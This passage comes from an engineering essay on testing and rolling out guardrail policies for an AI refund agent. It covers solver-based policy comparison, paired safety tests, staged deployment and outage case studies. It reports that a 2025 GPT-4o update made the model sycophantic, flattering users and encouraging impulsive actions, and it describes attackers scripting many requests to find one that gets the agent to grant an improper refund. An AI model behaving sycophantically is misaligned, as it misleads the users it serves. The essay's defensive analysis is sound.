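is true, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If no such request exists, the update has loosened nothing. Swapping the two policies finds requests that the update newly blocks. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* sorts the results into four groups: the policies are equivalent, the new one is more permissive, it is less permissive, or each allows something that the other denies.

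Nobody can try every request, because the possible combinations of names, amounts and dates are practically endless. An SMT solver avoids this by treating the parts of the request as unknowns, as in algebra. It searches for values that make the formula true and either returns them as a counterexample or proves that there are none. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, where the theories are rules for handling things like numbers and text.)

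AWS built a tool called Zelkova to do this for its own access policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that some customers had been searching their policies for warning signs such as wildcards. These searches are unreliable because they do not fully account for how a policy's statements combine. One of the paper's example policies lets everyone read a course folder but forbids students to read the exam answers, so anyone who is not a student can read them. Zelkova answers 99% of queries about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, fast enough to run on every write.

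AWS customers can run a similar comparison through IAM Access Analyzer. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own username. The new policy omits that condition, and the check returns `FAIL`. AWS's sample pipeline runs the check on each pull request and posts any failure as a comment. In the web console, the comparison is optional, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, so someone can save a policy there without running it.

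Cedar's designers left out features such as general loops so that a solver could analyse every valid policy exactly. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Zelkova as sound but not complete, which means its result is reliable when it finds no problem, but it can also report a problem that doesn't exist. Machine-checked proofs show that the Cedar analyses are both sound and complete, assuming the solver itself is correct.

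Those proofs cover a Lean model of the analysis, but the service AWS runs is written in Rust. AWS therefore feeds random inputs to both versions every day and checks whether their answers differ. Similar testing of CrowdStrike's validator against its detection software might have exposed the missing input if some of the random rules had a specific value in the 21st field.

### One changed word in the refund rule

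Suppose the shop's rule allows a refund if the amount is at most $100 *and* the customer is verified. During an edit, "and" becomes "or". With *a* for the amount, *v* for "verified" and ∨ for "or", the solver has to satisfy

(*a* ≤ 100 ∨ *v*) ∧ ¬(*a* ≤ 100 ∧ *v*)

It can do so with *a* = 5,000 and *v* = true, so it returns a $5,000 refund to a verified customer.

| Request | Old rule | New rule |
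|---|---|---|
| $50, verified customer | Allow | Allow |
| $5,000, verified customer | Deny | Allow |
| $50, unverified customer | Deny | Allow |
| $5,000, unverified customer | Deny | Deny |

A developer who tried one obviously good request and one obviously bad one would see only the top and bottom rows, where the two rules agree.

The solver stops at one counterexample, so fixing that example may not fix the rule. If the developer forbade all refunds above $100, an unverified customer could still get a $50 refund. The shop has to run the comparison again after every fix.

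Other edits that loosen a policy are harder to spot by eye. In an example from AWS, an agent may give a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount.

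The comparison also flags changes that people want. If the shop raises its cap from $100 to $120, the solver will correctly return a counterexample, such as a refund of $110. If the shop rejected every such update, it could never loosen a policy, so it should send the counterexample to a person who can approve the change. The shop also needs a fixed ceiling so that approved increases can't add up without limit. Access Analyzer can check updates against one by comparing a policy with a reference policy that sets the maximum anyone may grant. The shop could reject any update that allows more than its reference policy, and ask for approval only for increases within that limit.

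Requirements that people write down in advance are especially useful when software drafts the policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) is a framework in which a language model writes Cedar policies. It derives the requirements from reviewed documents and finalizes them before the model starts, so the model can't pass the check by changing them.

Even a proof that two policies are equivalent holds only when both use the same data. If someone marks every customer in the database as verified, far more people can get refunds, but comparing the policies finds no difference because the refund rule has not changed. The shop should treat edits to the verification field as policy updates too.

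### Paired tests for prompts and filters

No solver can make this comparison for a system prompt, because no one knows how to turn a large model's response to every possible message into a suitable formula.

Changing only a filter's threshold is a partial exception. If a filter blocks messages that score above 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.8 can only let more through. The shop still has to find out how many harmful messages score between 0.7 and 0.8, but it can do that from stored scores, without running the filter again.

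For everything else the shop needs regression tests, which check whether things that used to work still do. In a paired test, the old and new versions handle the same cases, with the same model, settings and scoring method. The cases should include harmful requests that the agent should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Without the harmless cases, a prompt that made the agent refuse every request would get a perfect score.

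A policy change can cause new failures without changing the total. Suppose the old and new versions each mishandle 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, but the old version refused 12 of the requests that the new one mishandles. Someone should read those 12, because they may have something in common, such as a new way to claim a refund for a stolen card.

Pairing also simplifies the statistics, because only the cases where the two versions differ help show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of six differences all favouring the same version would then be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so six new failures and no new successes would be fairly strong evidence of harm.

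A small test can easily miss a serious problem. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested adapting a model's responses to the user's state and recorded safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with the adaptation and 1 of 72 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper rightly does not attribute it to the adaptation. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the test could not rule out a large increase in failures. A gate that blocks an update only when the harm is statistically significant would have passed this one. A safer gate would require enough evidence to rule out any increase larger than the organization is willing to accept.

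The same prompt can also get different answers on different runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, up to 20 times on each prompt. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs raised this to 95%. Even when the majority result is correct, occasional runs can still fail. If an agent gives a harmful answer to some prompt 5% of the time, there is about an 86% chance (0.95³) that three runs will miss it. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, may not solve this. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs with the temperature at zero.

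### What a clean result proves

Suppose the new prompt passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests all passing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. The shop therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to the search for one stale server in a thousand. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

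Small test suites cannot rule out high failure rates, even when they find no failures. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false approvals in 20 trials of an evaluation method, which still gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false approval rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts are enough to support a claim of 1%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that claim, but it would have to be almost six times as large to support a claim of 0.1%.

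A rate of 0.1% may also be too high. An agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day would still fail in 100 of them.

A pass is weaker evidence when the developer can retry. A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If a developer makes ten rewordings that don't change the failure rate and submits each to a fresh set of tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the same tests are reused instead, the developer can adjust the prompt until it handles those particular cases. The shop should limit retries and keep some cases that the developer never sees.

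The tests also have to be independent and resemble the traffic the shop cares about. If 3,000 cases are rewordings of 30 complaints, they may provide evidence closer to that of 30 tests than 3,000, with a limit closer to 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used directly in the formula as a count of independent tests.

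The 3/*n* rule doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because it limits the failure rate only on requests drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker chooses requests that might fail. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets an improper refund. The prompt has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. An attacker whose script tries 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then send it again or post it online, and the failure rate on those repeated requests will be close to 100%.

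More random tests would do little about this. The shop can hire people to attack each new version and record how long they take to succeed, though a failed attack shows only that those people found no way in. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep the refund cap in the enforcement point, which limits an attacker to $100 at a time no matter what they have talked the agent into.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

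On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update changed the model, not a guardrail policy, but any team with a test suite may face a similar decision about whether to release a change.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that did well on most offline tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, meaning excessive eagerness to please, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the update on the strength of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

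The trial with users may have been a particularly poor test of this update. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it judged the trial by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would likely do well in both training and the trial. At the shop, a prompt that made the agent more generous with refunds would probably raise customer satisfaction too.

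OpenAI also found that changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together, which is another reason to test the assembled policy.

OpenAI now says it will block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. The shop could similarly let an experienced support agent hold an update until someone writes a test for the agent's concern. That would delay some harmless changes, but if the concern proved right, the shop would have the test for every later update.

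### A length limit in Claude Code

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released a change to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that made the agent's work worse. To make a new model, Opus 4.7, write less, Anthropic had added a line telling the agent to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing before the release found no regressions.

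While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the length limit on 20 April.

A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If the team tests each prompt on a different random set of tasks, it needs about 3,800 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it tests both prompts on the same tasks and the results differ on a tenth of them, it needs about 870. But adding tasks won't help if the tests don't measure what the edit damaged. Anthropic found the drop only after it broadened its tests.

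Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It has told its developers to restrict any change meant for one model to that model. The length limit was part of the preparation for Opus 4.7, but it also affected two older models.

Another fault from the same period shows how a test environment can hide a problem. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and a change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions.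 Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

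## Loading and rolling out a policy safely

After a policy passes its tests, it has to reach the servers that enforce it. At many companies it reaches all of them within seconds, while a new version of a program may take hours or days. Three large outages in 2025 began with changes sent out by the faster method.

### Why policy data escapes the care given to code

Cloudflare runs a network that protects and delivers other companies' websites. According to Cloudflare (2026), a new software version first handles employees' traffic, then a growing percentage of customers' traffic, starting with customers on the free plan. If monitoring detects an anomaly, the release can roll back automatically. Configuration changes skipped these steps until the company changed its methods after the outages. A new security rule reached 90% of servers within seconds, through a channel that Cloudflare's own teams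 also used for their settings.

Policy changes roll out quickly because a customer who blocks an attacker expects the block to work at once, and a worldwide usage limit has to be the same in every region. Although new data can make a program run code that it has never run before, engineers may also consider it less risky than new code, because the program that reads it has already passed its tests.

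*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang, Kooburat and colleagues, 2015) describes a more careful arrangement from ten years earlier. Facebook made thousands of configuration changes a day. A change could go first to 20 servers and then to a cluster of thousands, while software compared measures such as click rates with those on servers that still had the old settings. These trials took about ten minutes, after which the change reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds. Even so, 16% of Facebook's high-impact incidents over three months involved configuration, and in about a fifth of those a valid change had exposed a bug in the code.

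### Google Cloud on 12 June 2025

Google's outage began in Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google API is authorized and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, which appears in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), Google added a new kind of quota check there on 29 May and released the code region by region. This release could not reveal the bug because only a certain kind of policy change triggered the faulty code, and no such change had occurred yet. The code also lacked a feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn on the check gradually, starting with its internal projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the bug before it affected customers.

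At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update put a policy with unintended blank fields into the database. The database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control ran the new code, tried to use a value that did not exist, and crashed. Restarting did not help, because the same policy was still in the database.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes of the start of the incident, they had finished rolling out a "red button" that turned off the new check. Most regions recovered within two hours. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database that held the policies. Google had not made the copies wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts, as it should have. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at a time and direct some of the load to other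 databases.

The main disruption lasted three hours, until 1:49 PM. The last product to recover, a service for running AI models, returned to normal at 6:18 PM. Google's status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google froze manual policy changes until it had fixed the system. It promised to spread global data in steps, with enough time to detect problems, and to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. It also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that a broken check would no longer block requests. Failing open is sensible for a usage quota, where the likely harm is that some customers exceed their limits for a while. It would be a poor choice for the shop's refund cap, because a broken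 check would approve every refund.

### Cloudflare on 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of features, the traits it uses to make its prediction, and Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes. On 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind this file, and a query that had always returned one copy of each feature began to return duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it over the software's limit of 200, and the program that handles customers' traffic crashed when it read the file.

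Cloudflare was upgrading the database gradually, but the file went to every server. For a while, each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs elsewhere, happened to fail at the same time. The failures began at about 11:20 UTC. At 14:24 the team stopped generating new files, and by 14:30 it had sent out an older, working one. The last services recovered at 17:06.

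Customers on an older version of the traffic program saw no errors, but all their requests got a bot score of zero, which marks a request as coming from a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away real visitors. For an AI guardrail, a failure without errors could be worse than a crash, because if a content filter used zero to mean "harmless", the same fault would let everything through while the servers looked healthy.

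The December outage began with a security fix. Cloudflare wanted its firewall to examine more of each request because attackers could exploit a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released this change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). But an internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount of data, so engineers turned it off through the fast channel, which sent that second change to every server within seconds.

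Engineers followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch for firewall rules to turn off the tool. They had used the switch before, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule but then looked for the result the rule would have produced. Because there was no result, an error occurred and the server rejected the visitor's request. The bug had been in the code for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The fast channel was already under review because of November's outage, but the company had not finished the changes it believed would have limited the damage.

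### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare paused other work for a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", and announced its completion in May 2026. According to Cloudflare, a new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes into packages, releases them in stages, monitors server health and automatically reverses bad changes. Teams can use Snapstone for any setting, including data files like the one in November and switches like the one in December. Cloudflare says its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some presumably still do.

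Cloudflare's servers now keep the last known good configuration when they receive unreadable data, which the company calls failing stale. If a server has no earlier version, each product has its own rule about whether to let traffic through or block it. Cloudflare has also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. The service that runs customers' own programs updates the free customers' copy first. It had more than 50 releases in one week, so staged changes can still be frequent.

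Cloudflare is confident that these measures would have prevented both outages. That seems plausible, because the causes were simple and the new checks address them directly. But the programme also led to another outage, on 20 February 2026. Cloudflare (2026) traces it to a change meant to replace a risky manual procedure for removing customers' blocks of internet addresses with a safer automatic one.

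A week later, an AI guardrail caused an outage at Google. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change to the safety filter behind all Gemini models made the filter mishandle some requests and lose capacity. Customers in the United States and on the global service got errors for just under two hours, until engineers restored the old configuration and added capacity. Monitoring took 17 minutes to raise an alert. Google promised "mandatory validation checkpoints" in its release process, so changes to this filter could presumably be released without passing one before the outage.

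### Loading a policy, step by step

These failures suggest a procedure for the shop. The first six steps happen on each server, and the last two apply to the whole fleet.

1. Fetch. The server downloads the new policy to a separate place and leaves the current one alone. It waits for a short random time first, so that a thousand servers do not all contact the policy store together.
2. Verify. It checks the signature, the digest and the version number.
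3. Parse in isolation. A separate process reads the policy, with limits on memory and time. If the policy crashes this process, the live one keeps working.
4. Test. The separate process handles a few dozen sample requests, including refunds just below and just above the cap, and at least one request for each rule.
5. Replace atomically. The server builds the complete new policy in memory, then switches to it in a single operation. No request can see half of the old policy and half of the new one.
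6. Keep the last known good. The server stores the previous policy on its own disk and returns to it if the new one fails.
7. Release in stages. The policy goes to staff or test traffic, then to 1% of customers, 10%, half and all.
8. Stop on bad signals. If errors or unexpected decisions increase, the release stops and the affected servers go back to the previous policy.

Parsing alone would probably not have caught Google's blank fields, because Service Control crashed when it applied the policy to a request. The test in step 4 therefore has to apply the policy to requests. As CrowdStrike's crash showed, the test also has to run in the version of the program that serves customers. Cloudflare's December bug existed only in the older of its two versions.

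If the server in step 6 saves a policy under the label "known good" as soon as it loads, and the policy crashes the program a minute later, the server will return to that same policy after restarting. The shop could require an hour of normal service before a policy gets the label. It could also have the server count its restarts and go back to the older policy after three crashes in a row under the new one. A copy of the older policy must exist outside the store, or a restart could reload the bad one, as happened at Google.

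A policy that once worked can also become unsafe. Suppose the shop lowers its cap from $500 to $100 because fraudsters have learned to exploit the higher one. The $500 policy loaded and ran for months without an error, so a server that has trouble with the new policy will return to the old one and make the same fraud possible again. To prevent this, the shop needs a way to mark old versions as withdrawn. A server with no acceptable version left should pass every refund to a person.

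### How long to wait, and what to watch

A crash appears within seconds, but a change in an agent's behaviour takes longer to find. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent mishandle 1% of conversations. The shop needs to run about 299 conversations on the new prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it handles 100,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the new prompt, that takes about seven hours. At 10%, it takes 43 minutes. Someone or something also has to recognise the failure, and a single bad answer may look like ordinary noise.

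If the shop assigns each request to a random server during the rollout, a customer whose refund is refused under the new cap can try again and may reach a server that still has the old cap. Assigning customers to groups and giving each group one version of the policy prevents this and makes the results easier to compare.

Automatic rollback can undo a tighter rule that is working correctly. When the cap falls from $500 to $100, refusals and complaints will rise. A monitor that treats a rise in refusals as a fault would restore the $500 cap. The shop can avoid this by estimating the effect of the change in advance. If 8% of last week's refunds were above $100, the new policy should send about 8% to a person. A rate of 30% would suggest a mistake in the rule, and zero would suggest that the new policy isn't running, which a monitor looking only for increases would miss.

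### One request, one version

An agent's server may consult the policy several times during a request, to build the prompt, check the tool call and filter the reply. If the policy changes in between, the request gets a mixture that nobody has tested, such as the old approval rule with the new cap. The server should use the same complete copy of the policy from the start of the request to the end. If several servers handle parts of the request, the first can pass on the policy's digest, and the others should use that version or refuse the request.

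This works for requests that last a few seconds. But an agent may spend hours on a task, and if it kept the policy it started with, any rule the shop tightened in the meantime would not apply. For tool permissions and caps, the shop should choose the version again at each action. System prompts are harder to change partway through. The server can substitute the new prompt at the customer's next message, but any promises in the model's earlier replies remain in the conversation.

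Servers that keep local copies of the policy can also enforce an outdated version. Google addressed this problem in Zanzibar, the system that decides who may open what in services such as Drive and YouTube. The paper *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) calls it the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, and a colleague then adds confidential text. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the list made a few seconds earlier, before Alice removed him, Bob can read the new text.

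Always fetching the latest list from a central database would prevent this but would slow down every check. Zanzibar instead gives the application a token when the content changes, and the application stores the token with the content. The application sends the token with later checks, and Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the time the token records. A server can still answer from a local copy that is recent enough.

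The shop could do something similar by attaching the current policy's version number to each new refund request. If version 42 lowers the cap at noon, a request created at 12:01 carries the number 42, and a server that has only version 41 must fetch the newer one before it decides. A request created at 11:59 carries 41, so a server that still has version 41 could approve it under the old cap after noon. Zanzibar's rule likewise limits how old the permissions may be without guaranteeing that they are the latest.

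### A refund approved just before the cap falls

Even if every server has the latest policy, the shop can break its own rule.

| Time | What happens | Cap in force |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The agent asks to refund $450, and the enforcement point approves | $500 |
| 12:00:02 | The new policy takes effect on every server | $100 |
| 12:00:05 | The payment system pays $450 | $100 |

The approval was correct when the enforcement point gave it, but no longer correct when the refund was paid. A delay of three seconds may not matter much, but some refunds wait for a manager, and one approved on Friday might be paid on Monday even though the policy in force by then would refuse it.

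*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a gate designed for this kind of fault. While an agent reasons about what action to propose, the records, evidence, policy and approvals behind the proposal can change. The system records every input the agent saw, including the policy's version and digest, and seals this record together with the proposed action. Just before the action takes effect, the gate locks the current policy and the other inputs against changes. It then checks the proposal and releases the locks only after the action is safely stored.

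The gate has a strict mode and a compatible mode. In strict mode, everything the agent relied on, including the policy, must be unchanged when it acts. The $450 refund fails, and so would a $50 refund from the same moment, although both caps allow it. The agent would have to start again. In compatible mode, the gate rechecks the action under the current policy, so the $450 refund fails and the $50 refund goes through. The agent cannot choose the mode. Compatible mode seems better for a numeric cap because it enforces the new limit without rejecting harmless refunds. Strict mode makes more sense when the policy shaped the agent's reasoning in ways a final check can't detect, for example by specifying which evidence to ask the customer for.

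A recheck has to consider all the current values together. Suppose the shop also limits each customer to $200 of refunds a month. A customer has already received $40 and asks for $100 more. While the agent is working, another refund raises the earlier total to $90, and the shop lowers the monthly limit to $150. The request would be acceptable after either change alone, since $90 plus $100 is below $200 and $40 plus $100 is below $150, but after both changes the total would be $190, which is above the new limit. A gate that compared each change separately with the agent's old figures would approve the refund.

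In tests, the prototype stopped every fault that He and Yu introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each action. They chose those faults to test the design's own rules, so the result is stronger evidence that the prototype follows the design than that it would stop faults the design does not cover. The guarantee also depends on trusted software recording everything the agent sees. If the agent reads a file that the recorder does not cover, the gate cannot detect changes to that file.

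The shop could get most of the benefit with a simpler arrangement. The payment system would read the current cap and write the refund to its ledger in one database transaction, and a change to the cap would have to wait for that transaction to finish. Each refund would then fall either before or after the change. Lowering the cap cannot reverse a refund once the bank has the instruction. He and Yu also warn against letting an agent treat an action as done before the database confirms it, so the shop's agent should not tell the customer that a refund has gone through until the database confirms the ledger entry.

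### When a tighter rule cannot wait

Staged release protects against bad policies by leaving the old policy in force for longer on most servers. If the old policy has a hole that people are exploiting, the delay costs money or causes harm. Both Cloudflare outages involved systems that the company updated quickly to keep ahead of attackers. It concluded afterwards that near-instant change is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

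A rough calculation can help the shop decide. Suppose a staged release takes an hour and moves customers to the new policy at a steady rate, so that on average half of the traffic is still under the old policy during that hour. If the loophole costs the shop $3,000 an hour, staging costs $1,500. Suppose also that one update in 100 breaks the whole refund service, at a cost of $500,000. Releasing everywhere at once then has an expected cost of $5,000, so staging is cheaper as long as it catches nearly all such failures while they are small. The two options cost the same when the loophole loses the shop $10,000 an hour.

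If the shop shortens the stages so the whole release takes 10 minutes, the break-even point rises to $60,000 an hour. The shop should therefore have a quick set of stages ready before it considers releasing an update everywhere at once. Ten minutes is long enough to catch most crashes but too short to show that the agent has become rude to one customer in a hundred. The shop might accept that risk for a day while it closes a hole.

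The calculation treats all updates as equally likely to break something, but some are riskier than others. Adding a new kind of rule may run code that has never run before, as in Google's outage, while lowering an existing limit from $500 to $100 uses code that has already handled thousands of refunds. In an emergency, the shop should prefer the familiar kind of change, even if it is less precise. It might send every refund above $100 to a person for a day, then release a more precise fraud rule in stages. If the emergency limit is a mistake, some customers will get their money later than they otherwise would.

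When the shop releases a tighter rule everywhere at once, it can skip the waits between stages but keep the other steps, because checking a signature, parsing the policy in a separate process and running a few dozen sample refunds takes seconds. A server that rejects the update should report this immediately, because it is still applying the rule that the shop urgently wants to replace.

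## Emergency changes, exemptions and unavailable validators

Organizations allow some policy updates to go live untested, for example when the validator is down or the hour-long test would take too long in an emergency. They also exempt some teams and models from rules that apply to everyone else.

### When the checker cannot answer

When a checker cannot return a result, it either fails open, which lets the unchecked item through, or fails closed, which blocks it. Live requests and policy updates need separate choices between the two, because blocking a request has different consequences from blocking an update.

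Suppose the shop's enforcement point loses its connection to the service that scores refund requests for fraud. If it fails closed, no customer gets a refund until the service is back, unless the shop passes requests to staff. If it fails open, fraudsters get paid. The shop should therefore make this check fail closed. It might let a filter for rude replies fail open, since an occasional rude reply does less harm than a broken chat page.

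OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the models running on OpenAI's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system fails closed for requests, so model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. An outage would interrupt researchers, which is probably easier to accept than interrupting paying customers.

Blocking a policy update usually does much less harm, because the current policy stays in force. The agent keeps paying refunds under rules that have passed their tests, and the new rule takes effect late. Failing closed is therefore the better default for updates. It does serious damage only when the blocked update would have fixed an urgent problem, such as a cap that fraudsters are exploiting.

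Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, has the opposite default. If GKE cannot reach the Binary Authorization server, it allows the deployment and logs it, according to Google Cloud. One likely reason is that Kubernetes also creates pods to replace those that crash, so a checker that failed closed could stop services from recovering. That reason doesn't apply to a refund cap, which stays in the store when a server crashes.

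The log makes failing open less risky. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* lists separate messages for deployments that GKE blocked, those that used an emergency override, those that went ahead because the checker was unavailable, and those that broke a rule in dry-run mode. An operator can search for the unchecked deployments and examine them afterwards. A timeout also counts as an unavailable checker. If the shop copied this design, the check would be more likely to time out on a long, complicated policy than on a short one, so the policies that most needed a test might take effect without one.

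### How many changes go through unchecked

Suppose the shop makes 2,000 routine changes and 40 emergency changes a year. Its validator is down 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year, but it is down for 10% of the emergency changes because the failure that causes an emergency often affects the validator too.

| Type of change | Changes a year | Chance that the validator is down | Unvalidated changes if it fails open |
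|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Emergency | 40 | 10% | 4 |

Emergency changes are only 2% of all changes but two-thirds of the unvalidated ones. A planner who applied the 0.1% figure to all 2,040 changes would expect about two unvalidated changes a year instead of six. The four unvalidated emergency changes are probably also the most likely to contain mistakes, since people make them in a hurry.

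If the validator fails closed, two routine changes and four emergency changes have to wait until it recovers. Few people will mind the routine delays, but the shop may be losing money while the emergency changes wait. The shop can avoid the emergency delays by failing closed for every change and letting a few people override the block. At most four changes a year would then go live untested, each approved by a person.

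These figures treat outages as accidents, but an attacker might cause one on purpose to get a policy past a validator that fails open.

### Break-glass

Engineers call a deliberate, logged override "break-glass", after the pane that people break to reach a fire alarm. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that a developer can add a label to a pod's specification to make GKE deploy a program even if Binary Authorization's rules forbid it. GKE records each use in the audit log, and customers can set up an alert for new entries. It makes an entry even if the program would have passed, so the log doesn't show how often people needed the override.

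The GKE procedure has no step for giving a reason or setting an end date. The label stays until someone removes it, and if it is in a template, every pod created from that template skips the check. GKE still accepts an older form of the label, so a company that wants to ban overrides in one cluster would have to block both forms.

Google's Cloud Run runs containers without a cluster for the customer to manage. After a blocked deployment, its console shows a "Breakglass" button, and the user has to enter a justification before continuing, according to Google Cloud.

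The shop's override could be a command that releases a policy without the hour-long replay test. It would need five things.

1. A named person. Each engineer on call uses a personal account, because a shared one would hide who made the change.
2. A reason. The engineer writes down what is wrong before the command will run.
3. An alert. It goes immediately to people outside the engineer's team, and the engineer cannot turn it off.
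4. An expiry time. The override lasts four hours, for example, and every server checks the time itself, since a separate clean-up job might be down in the same outage.
5. A later review. The validator runs the skipped test as soon as it recovers. The next working day, a colleague reads the reason and decides whether the change should become permanent.

The override needs its own signing key, and the signed statement should record that an engineer skipped the test. If the engineer used the pipeline's ordinary key, the record would falsely show that the policy had passed.

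Only the replay test should be optional. The quick checks at loading, including the $500 ceiling, should still run so that a tired engineer who types $1,200 instead of $120 gets an error.

The reviewers should also look at the total number of emergency changes. Forty a year is nearly one a week. If most of them are ordinary changes that could not wait an hour, a faster test would help more than stricter override rules.

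### Facebook's outage in October 2021

An emergency route is useless if it fails together with the system it is supposed to repair. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went down for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook (2021), now called Meta, traced the outage to a command issued during routine maintenance of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command was meant to assess the backbone's capacity, but it disconnected every data centre.

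Facebook had an audit tool that should have stopped such a command, but a bug in the tool let it through. The company had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, so the exact bug is not public. As far as Facebook's account shows, the tool was available at the time, so a rule about failing open or closed would not have helped. Such a rule applies only when a checker cannot return a result.

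A safety mechanism then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses. If one of these servers cannot reach the data centres, it stops advertising its address to the internet. This is sensible when a single site has a bad connection, but the backbone was down, so all the sites did it at once. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them, so browsers could not find Facebook.

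The engineers could not connect to the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which are hard to enter, and the routers inside are difficult to modify even with physical access. Facebook thought this level of security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

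In the last stage, Facebook increased the load gradually, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and restoring everything at once could have caused new failures. It had long run drills in which it took a whole region offline, and that experience helped. But it had never run a drill in which the entire backbone failed.

The shop could lock itself out in a similar way, although the Facebook command changed a network rather than a guardrail policy. Suppose the shop's policy store, staff login service and the chat tool in which managers approve overrides all run on one cluster. A policy update that crashes the cluster would also remove every means of reversing the update. The emergency route needs its own login, its own network connection and a copy of the last known good policy stored elsewhere. The shop should also shut down the cluster in a drill and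 try to change the cap, because two routes that look separate on a diagram may share a part that nobody has noticed.

However, a second route gives attackers another write path. The shop can reduce this risk by limiting the route to one command that makes a server pass all refunds to staff. Someone who stole the credentials could delay refunds but not pay one out.

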